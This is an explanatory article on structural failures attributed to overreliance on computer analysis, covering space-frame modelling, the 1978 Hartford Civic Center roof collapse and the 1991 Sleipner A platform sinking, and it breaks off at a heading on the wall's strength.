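# Structural failures blamed on overreliance on computer analysis

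## How does a computer model lead to a built structure?

Engineers use structural analysis to predict how a building, bridge or offshore platform will carry its loads. They did this by hand until the 1960s and now do nearly all of it with computer programs. Engineering courses use a handful of failures as warnings against trusting those programs too readily, chiefly the roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut (1978), the Norwegian offshore platform Sleipner A (1991) and a pedestrian bridge at Florida International University in Miami (2018). How much the computer analysis is to blame in each case depends on which parts of a design the program does and which parts people do, and people ordinarily do much of the design work.

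### The roof and the model of the roof

A flat roof over a sports hall, 280 feet (85 metres) square, can serve as an example. Its proportions come from *Space Frame Structures* (1964), a paper that Naslund, a Chicago consulting engineer, gave at a conference on steel construction. A space frame is a three-dimensional lattice of steel bars. It has an upper and a lower grid of horizontal bars, called chords, joined by sloping web bars. Naslund spaced the chords 28 feet apart and, as a rough guide, made the frame one-twentieth as deep as its span, which is 14 feet here. A square roof built this way has 221 joints and 800 bars. The engineer designing such a roof settles all this from experience and the architect's plan before running any program.

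Next the engineer replaces the roof with a simplified version, called the idealization, that a program can analyse. Bars become lines and joints become points, and the engineer has to specify whether each joint lets its bars turn freely, like a hinge (a pinned joint), or holds them at a fixed angle (a rigid one). Real welded joints lie somewhere between. If every joint is pinned and every load acts at a joint, each bar carries only a straight pull or push, which makes the arithmetic far easier. But roofing often rests on the top chords between the joints and bends them. Naslund thought a frame worked best when the stress from bending was no greater than the direct stress, so in his kind of roof bending could cause up to half the stress in a top chord. The simplest idealization leaves this bending out, and the engineer has to add it separately.

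The model also needs boundary conditions, which are assumptions about how the structure is held at its supports or joined to its surroundings. Naslund preferred columns whose tops let the roof rotate, because a rigid connection there "needlessly complicates" an already difficult analysis. He suggested, for example, setting part of a sphere in a lubricated pocket. The engineer then designs the real support to suit the model, which works as long as the support can still rotate.

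The model also has to include the loads on the structure. Building codes give minimum figures for snow, wind and crowds, but somebody has to add up the weight of the building itself, including steel, roofing, lights, ducts and catwalks. The program uses these numbers without checking them, so if the roofing delivered to the site is heavier than the figure entered, the results don't account for the extra weight.

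### What the program works out

In the pin-jointed roof, each bar behaves like a very stiff spring and each joint can move in three directions, so the 221 joints have 663 unknown movements, less the few that the supports prevent. For each joint and direction, the computer program sets up an equation that balances the forces. Together the equations are written F = Ku, where F lists the loads, u lists the unknown movements, and K, the stiffness matrix, contains the bars' resistance to each movement. The program solves for u, calculates how much each bar has stretched or shortened, and uses that to find the force in the bar. This force is the demand on the bar, which it must resist under the loads considered. A problem of this size was too large to solve exactly by hand. Silman (2018), in *Structural Design and Thinking in Approximations*, recalled from his training as a structural engineer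 in the 1950s that with more than four or five unknowns, a solution "loomed as a lifetime chore".

A solid wall isn't already divided into bars as a lattice is, so engineers analyse solids with finite element analysis, a method that divides a structure into small pieces and solves for the forces and movements in all of them together. For example, a concrete wall six metres long and three metres high can be divided into half-metre squares, giving 72 squares that meet at 91 corners. This pattern of squares is called the mesh. A simple rule relates the movement of each square's four corners to the forces there. Because neighbouring squares share corners, the movement of one affects the next, and the program again looks for the set of movements that leaves every corner in balance. If the top edge of the wall is pushed sideways, each row of squares tends to slide over the row below. This kind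 of force, which tends to slide one part of a member past the next, is called shear.

A person chooses the mesh or accepts the software's default. The choice matters because the stress within each square can vary only in a simple way. This does no harm in the middle of a blank wall, but stress rises steeply towards the corners of a doorway, where a half-metre square roughly averages the stress and understates the peak. Smaller squares follow the rise more closely but require more equations. The program solves a coarse mesh as readily as a fine one and prints both answers to the same number of decimal places.

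### Demand against capacity

The engineer compares the demand on each part with its capacity, the force it can resist before it fails. Suppose the program calculates a push of 400 kilonewtons (the weight of about 40 tonnes) in a top chord that would fail at 1,000. Codes require a factor of safety, a margin by which capacity must exceed expected demand, so with a factor of 2 the engineer can count on only 500. The demand-to-capacity ratio is then 400/500, or 0.8, which passes because the limit is 1. If the ratio is above 1, the engineer picks a heavier bar and runs the analysis again, because the new bar changes the weight and stiffness of the model. Engineers usually repeat this process several times before the sizes stop changing.

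Engineers also make judgements when they calculate a member's capacity. A long, thin bar under compression usually buckles, suddenly bending or twisting sideways, rather than crushing. Stronger steel barely helps, because the buckling load depends on the bar's stiffness and length. For an ideal slender bar, this load is π²EI/L², where E is the stiffness of the material, I depends on the shape of the cross-section, and L is the length free to bow. Roësset and Yao (2002), in *State of the Art of Structural Engineering*, complained that the simplified models in everyday use had led some practising engineers to think of buckling as a matter of strength.

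The calculated capacity of a slender bar varies with 1/L², so the choice of L affects it strongly. Naslund believed that welded joints grip the chords firmly enough for a designer to take L as 70 per cent of the distance between joints. Using that value instead of the full distance multiplies the calculated capacity by 1/0.7², or about two. The programs of his day, however, treated the same joints as free pins when they computed the demand, which Naslund thought erred on the safe side in a large frame. Both assumptions may be reasonable, but a person has to notice that they treat the same joints differently.

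If the roof in the example is 50% heavier than estimated, the true demand on the chord is 600. With the correct weight, the ratio would have been 1.2 and the design would have failed its check. The bar still stands because 600 is well below its capacity of 1,000. The factor of safety has made up for the error, which may never be discovered. But if the joints also grip less than the engineer assumed, the bar can bow over the full distance between them. Its real capacity is then 490, and it buckles under the load of 600.

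The size of the safety margin comes more from experience than from theory. Newer codes split it into separate factors for load and resistance, justified by probability theory, but Roësset and Yao point out that the code writers tuned those factors to reproduce the results of older practice. That seems sensible for structures similar to those still standing, but it is less reassuring for a structure unlike any built before.

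### Connections, drawings and the people on the job

In the model, a joint is a point with no size, so it has no capacity to check against the load. In the real structure, the members meet at plates and welds or in a block of concrete. This nodal region, where several truss members pass force to one another, can fail even when every member passes its own check, so someone has to design it separately, often at another firm. *Engineering issues associated with delegated design* (American Society of Civil Engineers, 2025) lists steel connections among the parts that project engineers commonly hand to a specialist, and warns of gaps where one designer's work meets another's.

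The engineer of record is the licensed engineer who takes legal responsibility for the whole design. The Florida Board of Professional Engineers' *61G15, F.A.C* (2026) requires this engineer to make or approve every engineering decision that could affect public safety, and to be able to answer questions about those decisions, including the methods of analysis. The Florida Administrative Code's *Use of Computer Software and Hardware* (1993) makes engineers responsible for "the results generated by any computer software and hardware" they use. Under the code's *Design of Structural Steel Systems* (1993), the engineer of record may detail the connections personally or specify the loads and delegate their design to another engineer, but remains responsible for the structure and its connections either way. The delegated engineer may submit computer printouts instead of hand calculations, but only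 with enough of the assumptions, input and output for a reader to evaluate them.

The contractor builds from the drawings. On a steel roof, a fabricator sends its own detailed drawings to the engineer of record for review, then cuts and drills the pieces. Inspectors then watch the work. According to the International Code Council, which publishes the model building code used across most of the United States, the owner, engineer or architect hires the special inspectors, and the contractor is not allowed to. For buildings that would endanger many people if they failed, or that must keep working in an emergency, the code text in STRUCTURE magazine's *Part 3* also requires a design professional to look over representative parts of the structure on site.

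The people who inspect the construction compare the structure with the approved documents. Even a perfect inspection will pass a bar that matches the drawing but has half the strength it needs. An independent check, which US engineers call peer review, is meant to catch such errors by having people who did not produce the design review it, but not every project has one.

### Checking the sums and checking the model

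Engineers check a model in two ways. Verification means checking that the program has solved the model's equations correctly, and validation means checking that the model describes the real structure well enough for its purpose.

Silman recounts that in 1970 his firm took a program for designing steel beams to the New York City Department of Buildings and asked how to file the calculations. The officials told the firm to work prototype calculations by hand and submit them with the computer's results to show that the two agreed. This was verification, and a good test of the program, but it could not show whether the beam on paper resembled the beam in the building, because both calculations started from the same idealization.

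Silman's other case is Fallingwater, the Frank Lloyd Wright house in Pennsylvania, whose concrete cantilevers had sagged for 60 years before his firm repaired them in 2002. His engineers built a three-dimensional model and adjusted its stiffnesses until the calculated sag of every cantilever matched the measured one. This was fitting more than prediction, though having to match every cantilever at once left less room for error. The designer of a new roof has no sag to measure until it is built, and so must rely on laboratory tests, older structures of the same kind, or a rough estimate from someone who knows how roofs behave.

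### From slide rules to mainframes

Engineers of Silman's generation got into the habit of roughly estimating an answer before calculating it, because a slide rule does not show where the decimal point goes. For larger frames they had approximate methods such as moment distribution, which corrects the bending forces joint by joint until the errors become small. Engineers knew these methods had limits. *From Pre-historic Stickdomes to State-of-the-art Gridshells* (Berger, 2007) quotes a leading engineer of the 1950s who described the profession as molding "materials we do not really understand into shapes we cannot really analyze".

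The Sydney Opera House was one of the first large buildings to depend on a digital computer. Its roofs have more than 200 curved concrete ribs, and physical models had shown that the original thin shells would not work. *Sydney Opera House* (Debney, 2024) describes how the engineering firm Arup began in the early 1960s with a program limited to 18 joints. Arup's largest model had 136 joints, took three weeks to prepare and ran for four hours, at £1 a minute. Because of the cost, engineers had to justify each use of the machine and show that they had done enough preliminary analysis. Computing later became cheap, which removed that reason for working out a rough answer first. Debney's own model of one of the roofs has 1,304 joints and runs in under two seconds.

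King (1966), in *Electronic Computation*, found that by 1966 the great majority of larger American design firms used computers, although many bought results from service bureaus that ran the programs for them. The earliest users had written their own code, but that changed with general-purpose programs such as STRUDL, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released in about 1967. Weisberg (2023), in *Civil engineering software development at MIT*, reproduces a typical line of input, "JOINT 2 COORDINATES X 10.5 Y 20.6". An engineer could describe a whole frame in such statements without having seen the routines that analysed it.

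DeStefano (2007), a structural engineer with more than 30 years in practice, wrote that STRUDL seemed "heaven sent" to people used to hand calculation. He also blamed later software for producing a generation in which some engineers never developed a feel for how structures behave. Silman expressed the same worry more gently. Both were senior practitioners giving their impressions, and neither measured the effect. Neither was hostile to computers, and Silman's firm was among the first to write its own programs.

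Computers let designers attempt roofs with hundreds of interacting bars, sometimes before the hardware could easily handle the calculations. Kneen (2007) describes one roof whose stiffness matrix could have filled 1,400 megabytes, at a time when the second-largest computer in Canada normally allotted a job 256 kilobytes. The engineers got round this limit by using the roof's symmetry. As early as 1964, Naslund had strongly recommended using computers for space frames, on the one condition that the designer "completely understand what the program is doing". He thought the alternative, testing scale models, was dangerous because few technicians could do it well.

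## Why did the Hartford Civic Center roof collapse in 1978?

The middle of the arena roof at the Hartford Civic Center fell 83 feet (25 metres) to the floor at 4:19 a.m. on 18 January 1978, during the biggest snowstorm of the roof's five-year life. The building was empty, but about six hours earlier 4,746 people had attended a college basketball game there, according to Gammell's *Almost a Tragedy*. Tara Hoke, general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers, wrote in 2020 that people often cite the collapse as the classic case of relying too much on computers.

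The engineers relied on a computer program, which seems to have calculated the forces in the main bars roughly correctly. Their serious mistake was overestimating how much force the bars could take. They counted on braces to hold the bars in place, but the braces along the edges of the roof held them in only one direction, and the model they analysed included no braces.

### The design

Vincent Kling became the architect in 1970 and hired the structural engineers Fraoli, Blum and Yesselman. According to *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001), the firm proposed an innovative roof to save money. Gammell puts the saving at half a million dollars. The roof was a space frame like Naslund's but larger, 300 by 360 feet (91 by 110 metres). Its top and bottom grids of 30-foot squares were 21 feet apart, joined by sloping bars about 30 feet long called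 the main diagonals. The frame was deeper than the 15 to 18 feet given by Naslund's rule of thumb, so the engineers did not save money by making it shallow.

A 30-foot bar buckles easily, so the design included extra bars to brace the main ones at their midpoints. A layer of horizontal bars between the two grids braced the main diagonals, and intermediate diagonals ran up to the middle of the top chords. The roof had 4,455 bars in total, according to a 2009 student case study from Penn State. Four pylons, each 45 feet in from the edges, carried the whole roof, instead of the more usual columns or walls around the outside.

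Each main bar consisted of four steel angles (long strips with an L-shaped section) set back to back in a cross, about three-quarters of an inch apart. The angles are easy to connect in this shape because a plate can slide between them. But much of the steel is near the centre line, where it does little to resist bending. Martin and Delatte suggest that students compare possible shapes using angles with 5-inch legs, 5/16 inch thick. Four of these in a cross have a moment of inertia (the I in the buckling formula) of about 67 in⁴. Welded into a square tube, they have about 190 in⁴, so the tube could carry nearly three times the load before it bowed. It would also be several hundred times stiffer against twisting.

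The joints were also unusual. In most trusses the centre lines of the bars meet at one point, so the bars only push and pull on each other. At Hartford the top chords met at one point and the diagonals met some distance below it. This offset bent the bars, and the diagonals could brace the top chords only through a flexible piece of connection. The roofing sat above the frame on short posts of different heights, which let water drain. The designers also meant the posts to keep bending out of the top chords, but the posts prevented the roof deck from helping to brace the chords.

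### What the model left out

After the collapse, the city appointed a three-member panel, which hired the engineering firm Lev Zetlin Associates (LZA) to find the cause. LZA reported in June 1978, and most later accounts of the designers' analysis draw on its report. According to the report, as quoted by Martin and Delatte, the designers' model contained only the top and bottom chords and the main diagonals, leaving out the intermediate diagonals and horizontals. The designers applied the roof load only at the main panel points, the joints where the modeled bars meet. They left out the load that posts placed halfway along certain top chords at the edge of the roof, which bent those chords.

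LZA thought a fuller model would have shown the designer both the bending and the instability. The instability is easiest to see at the edges. The two intermediate diagonals meeting an edge chord at its midpoint lay in the same plane as the chord, so they could stop the midpoint from moving within that plane but not at right angles to it. If the designers had included a pinned joint at that midpoint in the model, its stiffness at right angles to the plane would have been zero, and the equations F = Ku would have had no unique solution. The program would probably have stopped with an error or printed absurdly large movements. But the model represented each chord as a straight member between main joints, with no joint at the midpoint, so the missing support had no effect on the results.

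*6 Hours from Catastrophe* (Bluma, 2023), a commercial training course for engineers, reports that LZA found the calculated forces correct but the model greatly oversimplified. That is plausible, because braces usually carry little force, and engineers often leave them out when they only want to know the forces in the main bars. But how much force those bars can carry depends heavily on the braces. The designers specified bracing every 15 feet. Since the model had no braces, they must have used the 15-foot length separately, when they calculated how much each bar could carry.

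### Why the bracing mattered so much

The effect of a brace follows from Euler's formula for the buckling load of an ideal slender bar. Take a bar of length L with pinned ends and a push P at each end, and suppose it bows sideways by a small distance y. The push is now off the bar's centre line by y, so it bends the bar with a moment of Py. The bar resists with a moment equal to its bending stiffness EI times its curvature. A bar bowed in a single smooth arc has the shape of half a sine wave, and its curvature at each point is (π/L)² times y. The two moments balance when

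EI(π/L)²y = Py, or P = π²EI/L².

The distance y cancels out, so at this load the bar can stay bowed by any small amount without springing back.

A firm brace at the midpoint forces a buckling bar to bend into an S, with two arcs each half as long as the single arc it would form without the brace. Halving the length of an arc makes its curvature four times as sharp for the same sideways movement, so the bar resists four times as strongly. The buckling load of a 30-foot bar is π²EI/15² with a brace at 15 feet, but only a quarter as much, π²EI/30², without one.

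The brace has to hold the bar in every direction, because a cross-shaped bar is equally stiff in all directions and will buckle in whichever one is unbraced. The edge chords at Hartford could bow over the full 30 feet. The interior chords had some bracing, but it acted through the offset joints, so it flexed like a spring instead of giving the rigid support the designers had assumed.

Martin (1999), in *Hartford Civic Center Arena Roof Collapse*, states that the missing edge braces reduced capacity by 75 per cent, which is what Euler's formula predicts. This figure is too high for many real bars, because the formula assumes that the steel stays elastic, meaning that it would spring back if the load were removed. For the cross made from 5-inch angles, the formula gives a buckling load of about 147,000 pounds for a 30-foot bar and 588,000 pounds for a 15-foot bar. But if the steel yields (begins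 to deform permanently) at 36,000 pounds per square inch, a common strength for structural steel, the 15-foot bar fails at about 436,000 pounds. Removing the brace then reduces its strength by about two-thirds. Real bars also start out slightly crooked or carry loads slightly off centre. Riccardo Zandonini, in proceedings published by the Structural Stability Research Council (1979), pointed out that such bars begin to bend as soon as they are loaded, so they fail below the load for a perfect bar. The formula also covers only sideways bowing, and a thin cross-shaped bar can fail by twisting.

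LZA calculated that the top chords on the east and west edges were overloaded by 852%, those on the north and south edges by 213%, and the interior chords running east–west by 72%. Martin and Delatte list these overloads as three design errors and the poor bracing as a further problem, but the allowable forces Martin gives for each type of connection suggest that the overloads and the poor bracing are largely the same fault.

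| Top chords | Allowable force as designed (lb) | Allowable force as built (lb) | Designed ÷ built | LZA's overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East and west edges | 160,000 | 15,440 | 10.4 | 852% |
| North and south edges | 185,000 | 59,000 | 3.1 | 213% |
| Most interior chords | 625,000 | 363,000 | 1.7 | 72% |
| A few interior chords | 565,000 | 565,000 | 1.0 | none listed |

An overload of 213% means the demand is 3.13 times the allowable force, and an overload of 72% means 1.72 times, which are almost exactly the ratios in the table. The east and west edges match less well, since an overload of 852% means 9.5 times and the ratio in the table is 10.4. It looks as though the designers used the chords up to the full capacity they had calculated, and the overload is how much they overestimated it. The missing brace alone cannot explain a tenfold loss of capacity on the east and west edges.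 Bending from the posts probably accounts for some of the rest.

### The load on the night

The engineers estimated that the frame would weigh 18 pounds per square foot, but it weighed 23, a difference of 540,000 pounds over the whole roof. Martin and Delatte call this an underestimate of 20%, though the frame was 28% heavier than estimated. According to Penn State's account, the construction manager also changed the roofing material, which raised the dead load (the permanent weight of the building) by 20%. It isn't clear whether this increase was separate from the frame's extra weight.

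The total load when the roof collapsed, including snow, was 66 to 73 psf. The roof should have been able to carry at least 140 psf, about twice as much. The extra 5 psf was only about 7% of the load that night, so the weight error was small compared with the errors in capacity.

Most of the load on the roof was its own weight. The engineers Loomis and Loomis, who also investigated the collapse, put the snow at 14 to 19 psf, about a quarter of the total. Sports Illustrated's *And the Roof Came Tumbling Down* (1978), however, described the roof as falling under "a huge layer of snow and ice".

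LZA concluded that the roof had begun to fail as soon as the builders completed it. A photograph from the construction period shows two top chords visibly bowed. A slender bar that bows usually keeps carrying roughly its buckling load while neighbouring bars take up the extra, so the edge chords had probably been passing force to the rest of the roof from the beginning. This may explain how the roof stood for five years despite such large calculated overloads. When the snow came, the most overstressed chords buckled further and the bars around them followed. This shifted the bottom layer from tension into compression, and it buckled as well. Two large folds formed across the roof, the centre dropped, and the corners flew up.

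### The warnings

The builders assembled the frame on the ground. Before they lifted it, the inspection agency gave the engineers the first warning, that some of the joints had moved more than they should have, but the engineers did nothing about it.

Hydraulic jacks then raised the frame to the top of the pylons. The computer analysis had predicted that the finished roof would sag 13 inches in the middle and rise 6 inches at the corners. A survey before the roof deck went on found twice the predicted deflection. According to Martin and Delatte, the engineers replied that such differences between theory and reality were to be expected. In Hoke's account, they said the computer's calculations had included some simplifying assumptions.

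A difference this large needed a better explanation. In a linear model such as F = Ku, doubling the load doubles the movement. At that stage the load was mostly the weight of the frame, and a frame 28% too heavy would sag about 28% more than predicted. To sag 100% more, it would also have to be about two-thirds as stiff as the model. Slipping bolts could explain part of this, but so could bowed chords, because a bowed bar shortens much more under load than a straight one. The engineers may not have known the frame's true weight in 1973, but they could have had it checked and then looked for the cause of any sag the weight didn't explain.

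The next warning came from the subcontractor who was attaching fascia panels to the outside of the roof. The frame had sagged so much that the supports for the panels did not fit. The project manager told him to "deal with the problem or be responsible for delays", so he cut some of the supports to fit and remade others. After the collapse, investigators found 3/8-inch steel cables strung through the weakest parts of the frame. Penn State's account reports speculation that someone had used them to pull the roof back into shape for the panels, though every contractor denied installing them.

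In 1974, the year after the builders completed the roof, a citizen told the engineers that it was sagging and seemed unsafe, though Hoke places this complaint after the arena opened to the public in 1975. The engineers and the contractor assured the city that the roof was fine. A newspaper story from May 1978 suggested that ironworkers had seen the frame distort and had vowed never to enter the finished building, but the story appeared after the roof had fallen, so hindsight may have influenced what they remembered.

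Martin and Delatte blame the engineers' inaction on confidence in the design and in the computer analysis that supported it. Their account of the engineers' replies comes from a book published in 1992, so the exact words are uncertain. If the account is accurate, the engineers said the computer's figures were only approximate, rather than claiming they must be right, and used that as a reason to dismiss a measurement that contradicted them. Even when a model's approximations explain some extra sag, they don't show that it is harmless.

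The owners took more care with the replacement roof. Frank Russo, the arena's first general manager, recalls in *Renovations, Improved Construction, Hockey and Music Saved the PeoplesBank Arena* (Bedigian, 2026) that staff measured its deflection at least twice a year. They did this by checking the four corners, a method he calls "very crude".

### Rival explanations

Loomis and Loomis agreed with LZA that gross design errors had caused a progressive failure that began the day the roof was completed. But LZA thought the top chords had bowed sideways, while Loomis and Loomis thought the compression members had twisted along their length, which engineers call torsional buckling.

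In *Torsional Buckling Study of Hartford Coliseum*, Loomis, Loomis and colleagues (1980) used their own computer analysis to test whether torsional buckling, or twisting under compression, caused the collapse. They found that the top members and the compression diagonals near the pylons were already close to twisting the day before, and that another 12 to 15 psf would bring the roof down. They estimated the snow at 14 to 19 psf, which was just enough. After comparing the analysis with the deflections during construction, the snow load and the way the wreckage lay, they found "a high degree of probability" that torsional buckling was the primary cause. They advised engineers not to use cross-shaped sections in compression without satisfactory test data.

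The two theories differ on how much better bracing would have helped. Proper braces at the midpoints would have greatly reduced the danger of sideways bowing but done little to prevent twisting, because the load at which a cross-shaped bar twists depends mainly on the width and thickness of its arms and hardly at all on its length. If Loomis and Loomis were right, the roof could have been in danger even with all its bracing in place. The match between their predicted load and the snow is good evidence for their theory, though it depends partly on their own estimate of the snow. The bowed chords in the construction photograph support LZA's theory. Both kinds of buckling may have contributed, and the designers' model would have shown neither, because it treated each bar as a line between two main joints.

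Hannskarl Bandel, a structural consultant, instead blamed a faulty weld connecting the scoreboard to the roof. According to Penn State's summary of his theory, the weld released enough energy when it broke to bring down the whole structure. None of the other investigators agreed with him, and a weld that broke in 1978 would not explain why, in 1973, the roof had sagged twice as far as predicted.

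Bandel worked for the architect's insurance company, which had an interest in blaming something other than the design. LZA's client, the city, also had interests, since it owned the building and later sued the firms that had designed and built it. It is less certain who hired Loomis and Loomis, but Bluma writes that Charles Thornton, LZA's president, hired them for a second, independent investigation. If so, their disagreement with LZA about the type of buckling makes their agreement about the design errors somewhat more persuasive. Fraoli, Blum and Yesselman disputed LZA's findings, and the trade magazine Engineering News-Record reported their defence of the design in the same month as LZA's report.

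### Who was supposed to notice

A construction manager coordinated the work under five separate subcontracts. According to Bluma, Bethlehem Steel made the detailed drawings and fabricated the parts. Bluma blames the missing braces and offset connections on poor communication between the steel company and the engineers. Sources differ on whether these were faults in the design or in the construction. The engineers had assumed bracing that the finished roof did not have, and nobody compared the roof with their assumptions carefully enough to notice.

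The architect had recommended hiring a qualified structural engineer to oversee construction. The construction manager refused, calling it a waste of money, and said he would inspect the work himself. After the collapse he argued that he had been responsible only for building the design correctly, and that the design was at fault. LZA called the absence of a full-time structural engineer with experience of long-span roofs "a serious mistake", and thought the bowed chords should have alerted the inspectors. It also found ordinary faults that an experienced inspector might have caught. Some spacer plates were so far apart that a single angle could buckle by itself, and the builders had put some diagonals in the wrong place.

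No one independently checked the design either. Martin and Delatte report that Hartford's department of licenses and inspection usually required peer review for projects of this size but did not require it here. According to Penn State's account, the arena was exempt because the city owned it and imposed the rule only on private developers. LZA believed that a second opinion would probably have exposed the errors. A reviewer would have found the problem by asking what held the middle of an edge chord in place, but not by rerunning the same model, which would have produced the same forces. Connecticut has since become one of the few states to require peer review for certain buildings.

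The parties settled the lawsuit out of court six years after the collapse, so no court ruled on which explanation was correct or on who is responsible for the safety of a whole structure when several firms divide the work. MetaFilter's *Hartford Civic Center Collapse* (2008), a forum discussion, reproduces a New York Times report of 28 March 1984 on the terms. The city could receive $1.8 million and its co-plaintiff, the Travelers Insurance Company, more than $10.6 million. The main defendants were Bethlehem Steel, two construction companies, the structural engineers and the architects. Penn State's account puts the settlement at $25 million, about half the original claim, and the discrepancy remains unexplained.

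## Why did the Sleipner A platform sink in 1991?

The concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank in the Gandsfjord near Stavanger on 23 August 1991, while its builders were lowering it in the water for a test. An internal wall broke, and seawater came in faster than the pumps could remove it. The calculated force was only about half the real force where the wall broke, whereas the computer program used for Hartford had calculated the forces in the main bars roughly correctly.

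The designers also overestimated how much force the wall could take and put too little steel in it. Correcting the computed force alone would probably not have saved the platform.

### The concrete base

The builder, Norwegian Contractors, had already completed eleven platforms of the same type, called Condeeps. A Condeep stands on the sea floor, held in place by its own weight. Its foot is a cluster of hollow concrete cells, a few of which continue upwards as shafts that carry the steel deck. The Sleipner base was 110 metres high and had 24 cells, four of which extended into shafts. It was fairly small for a Condeep, and the company had just begun work on a platform more than three times as tall.

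*Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) describes how a Condeep is built. Workers cast the bottom of the cells in a dry dock, float it out into a fjord and build the walls while the structure floats. They then let water into the cells until the base is almost submerged, float the deck over the top and pump the water out, so that the base rises and lifts the deck. During this operation, called deck mating, the base sits about 20 metres deeper than it will in service. The walls therefore face their highest water pressure before the platform leaves the fjord.

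On land, an engineer who is unsure about a wall can make it thicker, but a Condeep with walls that are too thick will not float, or will be unstable when tugs tow it out to sea. Designers therefore used rather low factors of safety and tried to use no more concrete than they needed. At Sleipner they specified curved outer walls 490 millimetres thick instead of rounding up to 500.

The outer walls of the cells were curved, but the walls between neighbouring cells were straight. Where the straight walls met, they enclosed 32 small triangular voids called tricells. These were open at the top, so the sea filled them once the tops of the cells went under. The drilling shaft beside some of the tricells had no matching column of water to balance the pressure. The water therefore pushed the tricell walls outwards, away from the corners that held them, whereas the load on a floor beam presses it onto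 its supports. The corners needed steel to tie the walls together.

Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, a University of Oslo working paper on the design team, found that the open tops were a change from earlier practice. The Gullfaks platforms, built in the 1980s for deeper water, had closed tricells with pipes that let the builders control the pressure inside. Sleipner's tricells each had a hole 50 centimetres across in the top. Wackers could not establish why the designers chose this, though it saved the cost of the pipework. The holes also meant the sea could keep pouring through if a tricell wall broke.

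### Eighteen minutes

The people on board heard a loud bang at 05:49, followed by two smaller ones. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991), they saw fog form in the drilling shaft and heard a roar like a waterfall. The Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* reports a leak of almost 1,000 tonnes of water a minute. The crew started the ballast pumps at once, but the base sank in about 18 minutes. The cells imploded on the way down, and seismological stations recorded the impact on the seabed as a magnitude 3 event.

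Engineers often give water pressure as a head, meaning the height of water above a given point. Collins and colleagues put the head on the broken wall at about 65 metres. The builders had planned to lower the base another 5 metres, which would have raised the head to 70 metres. With a factor of safety of 1.5, the wall should have held until the head reached 105 metres.

Nobody died in the sinking. Lindberg's *Sleipner A GBS*, part of the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's history of the platform's operator, Statoil (now Equinor), records that all 22 people on board got off without injury. Bad.Technology's *Sleipner A*, a web page about technical failures, wrongly reports that one worker was killed. Wackers explains that there was no public inquiry because nobody had died and the sinking had not damaged the environment. That left the investigation to Statoil and Norwegian Contractors, which both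 had money at stake.

Sources disagree on the cost. Soon after the sinking, Oil & Gas Journal's *Substructure Sinking May Delay Sleipner Gas* valued the structure at 1.3 billion kroner, or $194 million, and Collins and colleagues give $180 million. Lindberg's later figure, in the operator's history, is about 1.8 billion kroner, or roughly $270 million at the same exchange rate, and he adds that insurers paid out 2.3 billion. Many accounts quote a total loss of $700 million, about twice the insurance payout. Collins and colleagues also use this figure but don't break it down. The operator's history is the better source for the structure itself, so 1.8 billion kroner is the best figure for it, with $700 million as a loose estimate of the wider loss.

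### The force at the end of the wall

An engineer can find the shear in a tricell wall with a few lines of arithmetic. NAFEMS, an association for engineers who use computer simulation, set the problem as an exercise for its members. The simplified wall in NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016) corresponds to a wall 5 metres long between its corners and 55 centimetres thick.

Take a horizontal strip of this wall 1 metre high, with a head of 70 metres. Water pressure rises by about 10 kilonewtons per square metre for every metre of depth, so the pressure on the strip is about 700 kilonewtons per square metre. The strip has an area of 5 square metres, so the total push is 3,500 kilonewtons. The wall is the same at both ends, so each end carries half:

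V = pressure × span ÷ 2 = 700 × 5 ÷ 2 = 1,750 kilonewtons.

This force equals the weight of about 175 tonnes on each metre of the wall's height. It doesn't depend on how stiff the wall or its corners are, because the ends of the strip have to balance the water's push on the span between them.

Statoil's inquiry found that, in the area that failed, the shear forces from the computer analysis were only 53% of the correct values. For the wall in the example, the program's figure would have been about 930 kilonewtons instead of 1,750. Most accounts therefore describe a 47% underestimate, though Wackers and NAFEMS report slightly smaller shortfalls of 43% and 45%, respectively.

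### How the analysis lost half the force

The designers used NASTRAN, a commercial finite element program, to model the whole structure at once. Statoil counted 23,000 elements in the model, but these had to cover 24 cells, their domes and four shafts, so each tricell wall got only a few.

The tricell walls had even fewer finite elements by the end. According to Wackers, the team had thinned the walls to save concrete and then found that the tricell walls were too long for their thickness. So they filled the sharp corners of the tricells with small triangles of concrete, which shortened the walls between their supports. The team thought this was a smart solution because it added little weight. It also reduced the number of elements across the wall from six to four, which the team didn't expect to matter. Some elements in the tricells were skewed, with corners 13 or 26 degrees off a right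 angle.

NAFEMS's exercise shows why this could produce such a large error. Suppose the pressure on the 5-metre wall is 1 newton per square metre, so the shear at each end is 2.5 newtons. The shear is zero in the middle of the wall and rises in a straight line towards the ends. The simplest elements give one shear stress each, at their centre. If each half of the wall is one rectangular element, the centre is halfway between the middle of the wall and its end. The program gives a stress there of 2.27 newtons per square metre, and multiplying by the thickness of 0.55 metres gives a shear of 1.25 newtons.

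The reported shear of 1.25 newtons is correct at the centre of the element, but the shear at the end of the wall is twice as large, at 2.5 newtons. An engineer who treats the reported value as the maximum will underestimate the shear by half, unless they know that shear rises in a straight line and double the figure. With four equal elements across the wall, the centre of the outermost one is closer to the end, so the reported shear would be 1.875 newtons, or 75% of the maximum.

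Skewed elements make this worse, because the stress at their centre no longer equals the average across the wall. NAFEMS tried a mesh of distorted elements similar to those used at Sleipner. The calculated shear was about 48% too low even at the point where the program reported it, and about 62% below the actual shear at the end of the wall. NAFEMS's model is flat and uses simpler elements than the original, so these figures need not match Statoil's 47%, but the errors are similar in size.

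Refining the mesh improves the results only slowly. NAFEMS also tried adding up the stresses across the end of the wall, a common way of turning stresses into forces. Even with the finest mesh, the shear force varied by 0.47 newtons, about a fifth of the true value, depending on which side of the section the stresses came from. The wall meets its support at a sharp corner, where the theoretical stress is infinite, and this makes nearby results inaccurate. The stresses also tended to approach the correct values from below as the mesh was refined, so a coarse mesh could dangerously underestimate them.

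In NAFEMS's model, the forces at the corners of the elements, which the program has to balance against the load, gave a shear of exactly 2.5 newtons on every mesh, including the coarsest. So the Sleipner model may well have contained the information needed for a correct answer, and the engineers lost it by working from the stresses. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997), a conference paper from the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, called for more robust ways of calculating such forces, and for commercial software to warn users automatically when a result might be wrong.

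### The strength of the wall

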